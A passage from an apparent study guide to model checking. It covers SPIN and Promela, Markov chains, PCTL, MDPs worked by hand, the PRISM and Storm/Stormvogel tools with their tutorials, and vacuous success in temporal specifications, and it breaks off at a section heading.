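### Owl and SPIN

Owl, a Java library from the Technical University of Munich, specialises in deterministic and limit-deterministic automata. It includes Rabinizer, a set of translators from LTL to deterministic automata that an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM uses. Many of Owl's translations label each state with formulas, so a reader can see what the state means. Shmuel Safra's older general method of making automata deterministic loses this link between states and formulas. Křetínský and colleagues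 report that master's students have used Owl to write a complex translation in about 400 lines. Most learners will need Owl only if they have to produce such automata themselves. Owl and Spot share a file format, so Spot can draw the automata Owl constructs.

SPIN is the classic model checker built on the automata method. Its input language, Promela, describes processes that run side by side. The request system looks like this:

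```
mtype = { idle, asked, answered };
mtype phase = idle;

active proctype server() {
  do
  :: phase == idle     -> phase = asked
  :: phase == asked    -> phase = asked
  :: phase == asked    -> phase = answered
  :: phase == answered -> phase = idle
  od
}

ltl reply { [] ((phase == asked) -> <> (phase == answered)) }
```

SPIN writes G as `[]` and F as `<>`. If the file is called `requests.pml`, four commands check it and replay the counterexample:

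```
spin -a requests.pml
cc -o pan pan.c
./pan -a
spin -t -p requests.pml
```

The first command writes a checker in C for this model. In the third command, the option `-a` makes the checker look for accepting loops, and without it a liveness error is easy to miss. Adding `-f` turns on SPIN's fairness assumption, but the counterexample remains. The assumption only guarantees that a process that can always move eventually does, and *server* meets this condition by moving from *asked* to *asked*.

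SPIN turns the negated formula into a *never claim*, which is the Büchi automaton of step 2 written in Promela. The claim describes behavior that must never happen. Spot can read and write never claims, so a learner can take one from SPIN and view it as a diagram.

The standard book is Gerard Holzmann's *The SPIN Model Checker*. Kretinsky (2020) put it on the reading list of a course in Munich, together with Vardi's 1996 paper on the automata method. Merz's chapter, with its lift controller in SPIN, is an easier place to start. The modelling chapter in Baier and Katoen covers most of the Promela a beginner needs.

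## Markov models and probabilistic temporal logic

SPIN can show that the request system may wait in *asked* forever, but not how likely that is. Probabilistic model checkers work on models that assign probabilities to moves. The simplest is the Markov chain, in which every move is random. A Markov decision process (MDP) also has choices with no assigned probabilities, such as which action a robot takes.

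### Markov chains

A Markov chain is a tuple (S, s₀, P, L), where S is the set of states, s₀ the starting state and L the labelling. P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and for each s these probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. The request system becomes a Markov chain if, for example, each step in *asked* brings an answer with probability 0.1:

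```
idle      →  asked      1
asked     →  asked      0.9
asked     →  answered   0.1
answered  →  idle       1
```

The probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities, so the path idle, asked, asked, answered has probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A single infinite run usually has probability 0, so probabilities are assigned to sets of runs. The set of all runs with a given finite beginning has the probability of that beginning, and these probabilities determine the probability of every set that an LTL formula can describe.

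With probability 1, a run of a finite chain ends up in a *bottom strongly connected component*, a set of states that can all reach one another and that no move leaves. It then visits every state in that set infinitely often. The three states above form such a set, so with probability 1 the system answers infinitely often, without any fairness assumption. This would still hold if 0.9 and 0.1 were replaced with 0.999 and 0.001, because whether the probability is 1 depends only on the graph.

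In an infinite chain, unlike a finite one, whether a state is reached with probability 1 can depend on the exact transition probabilities. For example, if a walker on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … starts above 0 and steps up with probability p and down otherwise, it reaches 0 with probability 1 when p is at most ½, but not when p is larger.

### PCTL, and why probability 1 is weaker than "on all paths"

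PCTL, the probabilistic relative of CTL, has formulas φ about states and formulas ψ about runs:

```
φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P~b[ψ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ
```

Here ~ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, and b is a number from 0 to 1. A state of a Markov chain satisfies P~b[ψ] if the probability that ψ holds on a path starting there meets the bound ~b. U≤k is "until" with a deadline of k steps, and P≥b[G φ] is equivalent to P≤1−b[F ¬φ].

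Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads:

```
toss   →  toss    0.5   (tails)
toss   →  heads   0.5
heads  →  heads   1
```

AF heads is false at *toss*, because the path with only tails stays there forever. P≥1[F heads] is true there, because that path has probability 0. The chance of n tails in a row is (½)ⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows.

| CTL formula | At *toss* | PCTL formula | At *toss* |
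|---|---|---|---|
| EF heads | true | P>0[F heads] | true |
| AF heads | false | P≥1[F heads] | true |
| EG ¬heads | true | P>0[G ¬heads] | false |
| AG ¬heads | false | P≥1[G ¬heads] | false |

The formulas in the first and last rows agree on every Markov chain because a finite path is enough to show that heads can come up, and every finite path has positive probability. Those in the middle rows can differ because they depend on infinite runs.

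The right formula depends on what the coin represents. If the tosses are random and independent, P≥1[F heads] is the sensible requirement. If "tails" represents a program hanging, and a hung program tends to stay hung, the model's probability of 0.5 is wrong and the result means little.

To find the probability of reaching a target, a checker solves one linear equation per state. For a fair coin flipped until it lands heads, the equation is x = 0.5x + 0.5, so x = 1. Before solving, the checker has to find the states that can't reach the target and set their probabilities to 0, because a state that only loops to itself gives the equation x = x, which any number solves.

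A good exercise is Knuth and Yao's method for rolling a six-sided die with a fair coin. The part of the chain that can lead to a four gives these equations:

```
x0 = ½·x2
x2 = ½·x5 + ½·x6
x5 = ½
x6 = ½·x2
```

Solving them gives x0 = 1/6. Summing over the paths, 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + …, gives the same answer but soon becomes impractical in larger chains.

### MDPs and policies

Each step of an MDP begins with a choice among the actions available in the current state. The next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the chosen action. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) explains that the choices can represent an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components move, details that the modeller left open, or the decisions of a controller.

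A policy resolves the choices in an MDP by mapping each finite path to a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state, so it may use memory and randomness. A policy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains, so the MDP behaves as a Markov chain. Baier and Katoen call a policy a scheduler, while Forejt and colleagues call it an adversary, which is a good name when a hostile environment makes the choices.

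In an MDP, a state satisfies P~b[ψ] only if the bound holds under every policy. A model checker therefore checks P≥b[ψ] by computing the minimum probability of ψ over all policies, and P≤b[ψ] by computing the maximum. In a nested formula, each P ranges over all policies independently.

### An MDP worked by hand

In this MDP, *start* has two actions, and *goal* and *fail* only loop:

| Action in *start* | to *start* | to *goal* | to *fail* |
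|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A policy that always takes a reaches the goal with probability 0.6. A policy that always takes b reaches it with probability x, where x = 0.4 + 0.5x, so x = 0.8. Taking b once and then a gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and taking b twice and then a gives 0.75.

There are infinitely many policies, but Forejt and colleagues note that there is always a memoryless policy without randomness that achieves the minimum probability of reaching a target, and one that achieves the maximum. Here there are only two such policies, so the minimum is 0.6 and the maximum is 0.8.

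| Formula | At *start* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.6[F goal] | true | the minimum is 0.6 |
| P≥0.7[F goal] | false | always taking a gives 0.6 |
| P<0.7[F goal] | false | always taking b gives 0.8 |
| ¬P<0.7[F goal] | true | some policy gives at least 0.7 |

Suppose the probability of reaching the goal in a Markov decision process (MDP) is between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the policy. Then P≥0.7[F goal] is false, because the bound must hold for every policy. A controller designer usually wants to know whether some policy meets the bound, which is written ¬P<0.7[F goal]. The two formulas are equivalent on a Markov chain, so people who learn PCTL on chains and then move to MDPs can easily write the wrong one. Many tools avoid the problem by accepting the queries Pmin=?[F goal] and Pmax=?[F goal], which return 0.6 and 0.8 in this example.

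When there is a deadline, the best policy may need memory. If the system has only two steps to reach the goal, always taking *a* succeeds with probability 0.6, and so does always taking *b* (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Taking *b* first and then, if still in *start*, taking *a* succeeds with probability 0.7. A memoryless policy that picks randomly between *a* and *b* succeeds with probability at most 0.625.

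If waiting in *asked* is a choice rather than a matter of chance, the minimum probability of an answer is 0, because one policy waits forever. To exclude this policy, the modeller has to restrict P to fair policies, which requires fairness assumptions like those in ordinary model checking.

### What is new to readers from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the same MDPs, and readers trained in it will recognise the Bellman equation for the maximum:

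```
x = max(0.6, 0.4 + 0.5x)
```

Value iteration starts from x = 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, which gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on, approaching 0.8. Policy iteration can start with the policy that always chooses a. Choosing b first and then a is better, so it switches to b and stops there. Probabilistic model checkers use both methods.

The minimum over all policies is less familiar because reinforcement learning is used to find one good policy, whereas a guarantee for an MDP has to hold even for the worst policy. The equation for the minimum is the same, with min in place of max.

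Reachability probabilities are not discounted. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. Action a is then worth 0.6, and always taking b is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.5γ), which exceeds 0.6 only if γ > ⅔. With γ = 0.5, the agent chooses a and reaches the goal less often than it could.

Few people use such a low γ, but the same thing happens at ordinary values when the process is slow. If b stayed in *start* with probability 0.98 and otherwise succeeded four times out of five, it would still reach the goal with probability 0.8, but an agent with γ = 0.99 would prefer a.

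Without discounting, the Bellman equation can have several solutions. If we add an action *wait* that stays in *start* with probability 1, the equation becomes x = max(0.6, 0.4 + 0.5x, x), and every number from 0.8 to 1 solves it. The correct value is the smallest solution, 0.8. Value iteration converges to it when started from 0 but stays at 1 when started from 1. Optimistic starts like this are common in reinforcement learning.

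At the correct value of 0.8, *wait* and b look equally good, so a greedy policy may choose *wait* every time and never reach the goal. Forejt and colleagues avoid this by changing the recorded action only when the new one is strictly better.

The state *start* with the action *wait* is an *end component*. This is a set of states, with some of the actions in each, such that a policy using only those actions can keep the system in the set forever and get from any state in it to any other. End components have the same role as bottom components in Markov chains. Under any policy, with probability 1, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component.

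Model checkers handle LTL on MDPs this way too. They build the product of the MDP and a deterministic automaton, find the end components in which the automaton accepts, and compute the maximum probability of reaching one of them. Checking a formula such as GF a, which cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards over a finite run, becomes a reachability problem.

Model checkers can decide whether a probability is exactly 0 or 1 by searching the graph, as in CTL, which avoids arithmetic and its rounding errors. P>0[F …] and EF agree only for Markov chains. With *wait* in the model, EF goal is still true, but P>0[F goal] is false because the policy that always waits never reaches the goal.

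Value iteration approximates probabilities between 0 and 1. Tools often stop when the values change by less than some threshold, but that threshold does not bound the error. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, value iteration with a threshold of 0.001 stops at 0.74849, although the correct answer is 0.75. In the slow version of b above, the remaining error is 49 times the last change.

Slow convergence can also affect running time more than the number of states does. In their timings, value iteration took 369 seconds and 70,681 rounds on a consensus protocol with 166,016 states, but 3.5 seconds and 118 rounds on a network protocol with almost 1.5 million states.

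### Which texts to read, and in what order

The best place to start is Dave Parker's lecture course from Oxford. Its slides are free at PRISM's *Probabilistic Model Checking*, the course page on the model checker's website. According to the listing for University of Oxford's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2022), the course assumes no prior knowledge of probability or formal verification. The slides follow chapter 10 of Baier and Katoen closely and also cover continuous-time Markov chains, in which the state can change at any time rather than in steps. They explain the algorithms with small examples and mostly cite the literature for the harder proofs.

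| Text | Models | Assumes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker's slides | Markov chains in discrete and continuous time, MDPs | basic computer science and mathematics | most of the harder proofs |
| *Stochastic Model Checking* | Markov chains in discrete and continuous time | some probability | MDPs |
| *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* | MDPs, with a short review of Markov chains | basic probability | most proofs, fairness, continuous time |
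| Baier and Katoen, chapter 10 | Markov chains, MDPs | the book's earlier material on CTL and automata | continuous time |

*Stochastic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2007) presents the algorithms for Markov chains, including those for expected rewards, and applies them to a security protocol, power management and a biological pathway. It is useful for readers who prefer prose to slides or who need continuous-time models.

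The 2011 tutorial by Forejt and colleagues continues from where that one stops. It uses one four-state MDP for many of its examples, so readers can check the calculations by hand. After PCTL and LTL, it explains how to trade off several objectives and how to verify a system component by component. It mentions discounted reward only briefly and refers readers to chapter 10 for more of the theory and proofs.

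For someone who knows CTL, a good order is:

1. Parker's lectures 2 to 5, on Markov chains and PCTL. Lecture 2 introduces the measure theory behind probabilities of sets of runs, which a beginner can skim because the calculations need only products and linear equations.
2. Sections 3 to 6 of the 2011 tutorial, on MDPs, reachability, rewards and PCTL. Parker's lectures 12 to 14 cover much of the same ground.
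3. Section 7 of the tutorial, on LTL, after learning about deterministic automata.
4. Chapter 10, for the proofs.

Readers with a background in reinforcement learning can start with Parker's lecture 4, on temporal logic, and then go straight to the tutorial. Most of the equations in the tutorial's section on reachability will look familiar, but the section is still worth reading because it covers the problems that arise when the equations have multiple solutions and when reading off a policy.

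The first half of the tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska and Parker) is a quicker introduction to Markov chains and MDPs. The second half covers abstraction and timed systems, which a beginner can leave for later. The tutorial slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Baier, Katoen and Parker) cover fairness in MDPs. A newer survey with the same main title (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2017) adds more recent work and many applications.

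Melatti's *Probabilistic Model Checking* is an annotated version of Parker's 2011 slides, used for a 2025–26 course in L'Aquila. Some of the added comments are wrong, so the original slides are a better choice for learners. For example, Melatti writes that the single endless run in the coin example has no probability, when it has probability 0. Melatti also writes that a run reaches each bottom component with probability 1, but in the die example each of the six faces is a bottom component and comes up with probability 1/6.

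## Learning to use PRISM and Storm

PRISM and Storm do the same calculations as in the hand-worked MDP with actions a and b, but on models with thousands or millions of states. PRISM, first released in 2001, has its own modelling language and a graphical interface. Storm, open source since 2017, is a command-line program built for speed. The Python package Stormpy gives programs access to Storm's functions, and Stormvogel, which also works with Storm, is an easier Python library for building and viewing small models.

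Storm reads models written in the PRISM language, and stormpy and Stormvogel use PRISM's notation for properties. Learning PRISM's notation is therefore useful whichever of these tools someone uses.

### The PRISM language

The MDP with actions a and b takes about ten lines. Text after `//` is a comment.

```
mdp                      // the type of model

module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;     // 0 = start, 1 = goal, 2 = fail

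  [a]    s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=1) + 0.4:(s'=2);
  [b]    s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [stay] s>0 -> true;    // goal and fail only loop
endmodule

label "goal" = s=1;
```

Each line that starts with square brackets is a command. It gives the name of an action, a condition on the current state (the guard), and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. `s'` is the value of `s` after the step. The commands for a and b have the same guard, so a policy has to choose between them when `s` is 0.

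The properties go in a second file:

```
Pmax=? [ F "goal" ]
Pmin=? [ F "goal" ]
```

With the files saved as `agent.prism` and `agent.props`, the command `prism agent.prism agent.props` should print values very close to 0.8 and 0.6.

The PRISM manual explains several rules that are easy to miss:

- All changes in one update happen at once. If x and y are both 0, `(x'=1)&(y'=x)` leaves y at 0, because the right-hand side uses the old x.
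- If no command applies in some reachable state, PRISM adds a loop to that state and prints a warning. Without the `[stay]` line, the model above would give the same answers plus a warning. In a larger model, the warning often means that the modeller forgot a case.
- Integer variables normally need a finite range such as `[0..2]`, because most of PRISM's methods build every reachable state.
- If two modules use the same action name, they take that action together, and only when both guards hold.

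### The PRISM tutorial

The official PRISM tutorial has eight parts. Newcomers start with Knuth and Yao's method for simulating a die with a fair coin, and can then take the other seven in any order: a self-stabilising protocol, a robot, a drone, a power manager in continuous time, the circadian clock, a contract-signing protocol, and the dining philosophers, a puzzle about sharing resources. For someone who has just learned about Markov chains and MDPs, the die, the robot and the drone make a natural sequence.

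The die part also introduces the graphical interface. Learners load the model and step through a run by hand in the Simulator tab, trying to roll a six. They then generate random runs, check a property in the Properties tab and read about the calculation in the Log tab. PRISM provides the property `P=? [ F s=7 & d=x ]`, where s=7 means the roll is over and d is the number rolled. Plotting it for x from 0 to 7 gives 1/6 for each of the six faces and 0 for x=0 and x=7.

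Learners then repeat the plot using random simulation instead of exact calculation. With 10 samples, every estimate is a multiple of 0.1, so none can equal 1/6. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.012, and each further decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples.

The last exercise is to compute the expected number of coin tosses, which is 11/3. PRISM returns infinity if the target in the formula might never be reached. For example, the result for `R=? [ F d=6 ]` is infinity, because five rolls in six end on another number.

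#### The robot

The tutorial leaves most of its questions unanswered, which is awkward for people studying alone. The model in PRISM's *Robot navigation* is small enough to solve by hand. The robot starts in cell 0 of this grid:

```
0  1  2
3  4  5
```

Cell 5 is the first goal, cell 1 is a hazard, and the robot can never leave cell 2 or cell 3 once it enters. Going south from cell 0 leads to cell 4 with probability 0.4, to cell 1 with probability 0.1 and to cell 3 with probability 0.5. Going east from cell 0 leads to cell 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot in cell 0. From cell 1, going south leads to cell 4 or cell 2 with probability 0.5 each. From cell 4, going east always leads to cell 5.

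The first property is `Pmax=? [ F "goal1" ]`. Going south at the start gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. Going east until the robot reaches cell 1, and then south, gives 0.5, so the best policy takes the robot through the hazard. PRISM correctly selects it because the formula does not mention the hazard. The property `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U "goal1" ]` excludes that route and gives 0.4.

The second property, `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U<=k "goal2" ]`, gives the highest probability of reaching cell 2 or 3 within k steps without touching the hazard. For k = 1, 2 and 3, this probability is 0.5, 0.74 and 0.86. The best policy in cell 4 depends on the time left. With one step left, the robot should go west, which reaches cell 3 with probability 0.6. With two steps left, it should go east and then north, which succeeds with probability 0.9. A learner can see this change by viewing the policy in PRISM after checking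 the property.

#### The drone

In PRISM's *Autonomous drone*, a drone has to fly past an obstacle from the bottom to the top of a grid 5 cells wide and 6 high. Each action works as intended with probability 0.7. The wind pushes the drone to one side, pushes it to the other, or holds it in place, each with probability 0.1.

Learners first write their own policy as a second module that shares the drone's action names, so each action happens only when the policy allows it. The sample policy flies up in columns 1 and 2 and left in the others. It reaches the goal with a probability of only about 0.59 and crashes with probability 0.20. In the remaining cases the drone gets stuck in the top-row cell beside the goal, where the policy allows only "up", which is impossible there. Learners can find this error from PRISM's warning about states without moves. Changing the guard for "left" to `x >= 3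 | y = N` fixes it and raises the probability of success to 0.80.

The tutorial recommends `!"crashed" U "goal"` in place of `F "goal"`. In this model the two formulas give the same answer, because a crashed drone can't move. Writing the longer one is still a better habit, since it stays correct if someone later changes what happens after a crash.

The drone part then makes the wind uncertain. In column x, the probability of each push lies between 0.1 − x·e and 0.1 + x·e, so the wind is less certain further to the right. With e = 0, the best route is a detour to the right of the obstacle. As e grows, the worst case on that route gets worse, and above some value of e, flying straight up the left side is better. Learners plot the worst-case probability against e to find where the best policy changes.

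### The Orchard game in Stormvogel

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) teaches Storm through a children's board game. All the code is available as runnable notebooks. Readers should be generally familiar with MDPs but don't need to know the PRISM language, because the model is written in ordinary Python.

Four functions describe a Stormvogel model: which actions are available in a state, what each action leads to, which labels hold, and what rewards apply. In this style, the MDP with actions a and b looks like this:

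```python
import stormvogel

class Agent(stormvogel.bird.State):
    def __init__(self, place):
        self.place = place
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return self.place == other.place
    def __hash__(self):
        return hash(self.place)

def available_actions(state):
    return ["a", "b"] if state.place == "start" else ["stay"]

def delta(state, action):
    if action == "a":
        return [(0.6, Agent("goal")), (0.4, Agent("fail"))]
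    if action == "b":
        return [(0.5, state), (0.4, Agent("goal")), (0.1, Agent("fail"))]
    return [(1, state)]

def labels(state):
    return [state.place]

model = stormvogel.bird.build_bird(
    modeltype=stormvogel.ModelType.MDP, init=Agent("start"),
    available_actions=available_actions, delta=delta, labels=labels)

result = stormvogel.model_checking(model, 'Pmax=? [F "goal"]')
print(result.get_result_of_state(model.get_initial_state()))
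```

It is longer than the PRISM version, but Python programmers can read it straight away and can use lists, classes and loops in larger models.

In the Orchard game, the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. There are four trees, each with four pieces of its own kind of fruit, and the raven starts five steps away. The players roll a die with one face for each kind of fruit, one for a basket and one for the raven. A fruit face lets them pick a piece of that fruit if any is left, and the raven face moves the raven one step closer. Only the basket gives the players a choice, because it lets them pick any fruit.

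Volk and colleagues begin with a smaller game that has two apples, two cherries and a raven two steps away. Its die has four equally likely outcomes. Storm computes a winning probability of 0.571, which is easy to check by hand.

| Fruit left on the two trees | Raven two steps away | Raven one step away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 1 | 19/24 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 0 | 20/27 | 4/9 |
| 2 and 1 | 145/216 | 13/36 |
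| 2 and 2 | 329/576 | 13/48 |

For example, with one piece left and the raven one step away, two of the four outcomes win, one loses and one changes nothing, so the players win with probability 2/3. The other entries follow in the same way from the rows above. The probability of winning from the starting position is 329/576, or 0.57118056, and Storm printed 0.57118054.

The table also shows the best tree to pick from when the players roll the basket. If the trees hold 2 and 1, picking from the fuller tree leaves 1 and 1 and a 19/24 chance of winning. Picking from the other leaves 2 and 0 and a lower chance, 20/27, because the empty tree's face on the die no longer helps.

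#### Keeping the state space finite

Stormvogel builds a model by starting from the initial state and following every action until it finds no new states. For the small game it finds 90. While the game is still going, there are 8 combinations of remaining fruit and 2 positions of the raven, which makes 16 situations. Each has 5 states, one before the roll and one for each outcome, for a total of 80. The remaining 10 states are finished games, 2 wins and 8 losses. The full game has 22,469 states.

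The model stays finite because it stores only the fruit on the trees, the raven's position and the last roll. The number of rounds has no limit, because a roll for an empty tree changes nothing. Storing a round counter in the state would therefore make the model infinite. Volk and colleagues instead count rounds with a reward, which adds no states.

They also warn that if the test for whether two Python states are equal ignores something important, such as the raven's position, Stormvogel merges states that should be separate and gives wrong answers. Stormvogel stops after a fairly small number of states by default, which catches runaway models early, but the full game needs a higher limit.

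#### Inspecting the model before checking it

Volk and colleagues recommend simulating some runs and looking at a drawing of the model before checking any property. Stormvogel draws small models as interactive graphs and can display the probability computed for each state. Another good test is to work out by hand how many states the model should have, since a forgotten case usually changes the total.

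Their PRISM version of the game shows how easily small errors go unnoticed. In the printed listing, one module has an action called `nochoice` and another has `noChoice`. PRISM treats these as different names, so the modules don't take the action together. The mismatch does no harm here, because the action is for a basket roll when all the trees are empty, and by then the game is over.

#### Policies and further questions

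The best winning probability for the full game is 0.631. The game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on how the players choose.

Storm can also return the best policy if the user asks for it when checking the property. The user can then fix that policy and check other properties of the resulting Markov chain. The players collect all the cherries with probability 0.77 under the best policy for winning, compared with 0.91 under a policy chosen only to collect the cherries.

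A policy for 22,469 states is a very long list, and turning it directly into a decision tree gives a tree with 15 layers. This is partly because Storm chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions, which hides any pattern. Volk and colleagues therefore use another tool, PAYNT, to search for a good policy that fits in a small tree. They add conditions such as "there are more apples left than any other fruit", and within a minute PAYNT finds the rule that the small game already suggested, which is to pick whichever fruit has the most left.

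Storm can also compute conditional probabilities. `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon" || F "RavenOneAway"]` is the probability of winning given that the raven gets within one step of the orchard, and it is 0.32. Here `||` means "given that" and `|` means "or", whereas many programming languages use `||` for "or".

#### When the dice are uncertain

Volk and colleagues then suppose that the die may be unfair, with each face having a probability between 5/36 and 7/36. This turns the model into an interval MDP. The best winning probability is 0.43 if the face probabilities work against the players and 0.80 if they work in the players' favour.

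An error of 1/36 in the dice matters much more than how well people play. In the small game, the best possible strategy wins with probability 0.571 and the worst with probability 0.556.

The range from 0.43 to 0.80 comes from an interval MDP, which lets the die's probabilities differ from state to state. The worst case therefore includes a die that becomes less likely to show apples just when the players need them. A single loaded die with fixed but unknown odds would give the same range or a narrower one. Storm also supports parametric models, which fit that case better because one unknown value can appear in many places.

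Hidden information adds a different kind of uncertainty. In one variant, another player secretly steals some fruit before the game starts. Players win with probability 0.666 if they can see the trees and 0.660 if they can't. Such partially observable models take much longer to check, and no algorithm can solve all of them exactly.

#### Numerical precision

By default, Storm aims for a precision of 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosen this to 0.1, Storm returns 0.5815061686029693 for the same game instead of 0.631, so the result is wrong from the first decimal place even though Storm prints sixteen.

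Few people would choose such a loose threshold, but the default can also mislead when a model changes slowly. On the slow version of b, which stays in *start* with probability 0.98, plain value iteration with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ should stop at about 0.79996 instead of 0.8. The die and robot parts of the PRISM tutorial include an exercise called "Termination epsilon" on tightening the threshold, which is worth repeating on any model whose answer matters.

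Another check is to run a different algorithm. On the full game, value iteration took 0.015 seconds, optimistic value iteration 0.018 and policy iteration 0.24, and all three agreed to about six decimal places. Unlike plain value iteration, optimistic value iteration also checks that its answer is within the requested precision, and here it took only 0.003 seconds longer. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares the main algorithms in two model checkers and recommends value iteration, including the optimistic kind, as a sensible default.

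### Comparing the four tools

| | PRISM | Storm | stormpy | Stormvogel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | ready-made for Windows, macOS and Linux; needs Java 11 or later | Homebrew, Debian packages, Docker or source code | `pip install stormpy` | `pip install stormvogel` |
| Models written in | PRISM language | PRISM language, JANI and others | the same, or built in Python | Python |
| Use | graphical interface or command line | command line | Python programs | Python notebooks |
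| Main learning material | manual and eight-part tutorial | website and 2020 videos | 2026 Orchard tutorial | 2026 Orchard tutorial |
| A beginner needs | basic probability | the PRISM language and a command line | Python and knowledge of MDPs | Python and knowledge of MDPs |

PRISM is the easiest to install on Windows. Storm supports most Unix systems, so Windows users will probably need Docker or a Linux environment. Heck, Leerkes and Melse developed most of Stormvogel at Radboud University. It relies on stormpy for model checking, so users need both packages for that. According to its package page, Stormvogel can also convert models to and from stormpy and work with Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments.

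PRISM has the best documentation for beginners. Its manual explains each feature with a small example, and every part of the tutorial comes with a model to download. Storm's documentation has improved a lot with the Orchard tutorial. Readers who want more examples can continue with *Riding the Storm in a Probabilistic Model Checking Landscape*, by Hensel, Junges and colleagues, which demonstrates Storm on simple models.

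Storm is probably faster than PRISM on large models. RWTH Aachen, where Storm began, says it dominated the 2019 and 2020 competitions for probabilistic model checkers, but this is the developers' own summary, and both tools have changed a good deal since. The next edition, QComp 2023, surveyed tools for newer kinds of models and properties instead of comparing their speed on the basic ones, so there is no recent neutral ranking. Speed hardly matters for learning, since Storm solves the full Orchard game in a fraction of a second.

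For large models, how a tool stores the model can matter as much as its speed. Storm can represent the 44,954 transitions of the Orchard game with a decision diagram of 946 nodes. It can also shrink the game by 95% by merging states that behave identically. For example, one apple and four pears is equivalent to four apples and one pear.

### Current versions

The current version of PRISM is 4.11, first released on 9 October 2026. Its new features include discounted rewards and linear programming as another way to solve MDPs. Storm has had discounted properties since version 1.11.0, announced in September 2025 (Storm, 2025). Readers from reinforcement learning can now use either tool to check how discounting changes the best policy.

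Since the same Storm release, `pip install stormpy` no longer requires a separate installation of Storm. Anyone who only wants to use Storm from Python can therefore skip the compilation step in older guides. According to the Storm project, its code moved to a new address on GitHub in March 2026, so links in older material may point to the previous one.

Storm 1.12.0 added checking of Markov chains with interval probabilities (Storm, 2026). The newest release seems to be 1.13.0, which Storm (2026) announced in May. It reads UMB, a binary file format for Markov models that PRISM has supported since version 4.10 in January, so a user can build a model in one tool and check it in the other. This is a good way to test a surprising result.

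### Which to start with

Most people should start with PRISM and work through the die and robot examples first. The simulator shows what a model does step by step, and the language is small enough to learn from those two examples. Someone who has never used a model checker will learn more from writing ten-line PRISM models than from running a long Python notebook.

Python programmers who already know MDPs, including most people from reinforcement learning, can go straight to the Orchard notebooks. They should build the small game in Stormvogel first and move to stormpy when they need features Stormvogel lacks, such as conditional probabilities. The PRISM version of the game is still worth reading, since many published models are written in PRISM's language.

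Storm on its own suits people whose existing PRISM models take too long to check or need too much memory. For researchers who want to write their own algorithms, stormpy is the better choice. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this by writing a small MDP model checker that uses a linear-programming solver. Its core is about fifteen lines of Python.

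## Judging whether a specification says what was meant

PRISM and Storm compute the probability that a model satisfies a given formula, while SPIN and NuSMV decide whether a model satisfies one. None of these tools can check whether the formula expresses what the user meant. If it doesn't, even a correct result doesn't show that the system behaves as intended, and it may do harm by making people stop looking for faults.

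The obvious formula for a robot that has to stop when an alarm sounds is G(alarm → F stop), where *stop* holds whenever the robot is standing still. If the modeller declares the variable *alarm* but forgets to give it any way of becoming true, the left side of the arrow is always false, so the formula holds on every trace. The model checker then reports success even if the robot never stops. Logicians call this kind of success vacuous.

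### Catching vacuous success

A model checker can find many vacuous successes by replacing one part of the formula with true or false, whichever makes the whole formula stronger, and checking the result. If the stronger formula also holds, the original success did not depend on the replaced part.

| Replacement | Formula to check | What it means if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| F stop becomes false | G ¬alarm | the alarm never sounds |
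| alarm becomes true | GF stop | the robot keeps stopping, alarm or no alarm |

Both checks should normally fail. The counterexample to G ¬alarm is a run in which the alarm sounds, and a user can continue it in a simulator to see what the robot does next. If GF stop holds, the reason may be harmless, such as a delivery robot that parks between jobs. But the original formula then doesn't test how the robot reacts to alarms, so it needs strengthening.

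A formula can pass both tests and still be wrong. G(alarm → F stop) lets the robot drive on for an hour after the alarm, and only someone who knows what the alarm is for can see that this is a fault. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, both using signal temporal logic (STL), suggest that people often miss such faults.

### Signal temporal logic

STL formulas are about measured quantities. The smallest ones compare a signal with a number, as in speed < 0.1, and every temporal operator has a time window. At time t, the operators mean the following:

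```
G[a,b] φ     φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b
F[a,b] φ     φ holds at some time from t+a to t+b
φ U[a,b] ψ   ψ holds at some time u from t+a to t+b,
             and φ holds from t until u
```

The alarm requirement can now include a deadline. With times in seconds, G[0,3600](alarm → F[0,2](speed < 0.1)) means that during the first hour, the robot nearly stops within two seconds of any alarm. It is easy to overlook that nested windows add up. The formula F[0,5] G[0,3](speed < 0.1) requires three seconds of near standstill that begin within five seconds, so the robot may take up to eight seconds to comply.

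STL can also measure by how much a signal satisfies or violates a formula. If the lowest speed within the two seconds is 0.04, F[0,2](speed < 0.1) holds with a margin of 0.06. If the lowest speed is 0.3, the formula is false and the margin is −0.2.

### The first experiment: 45%

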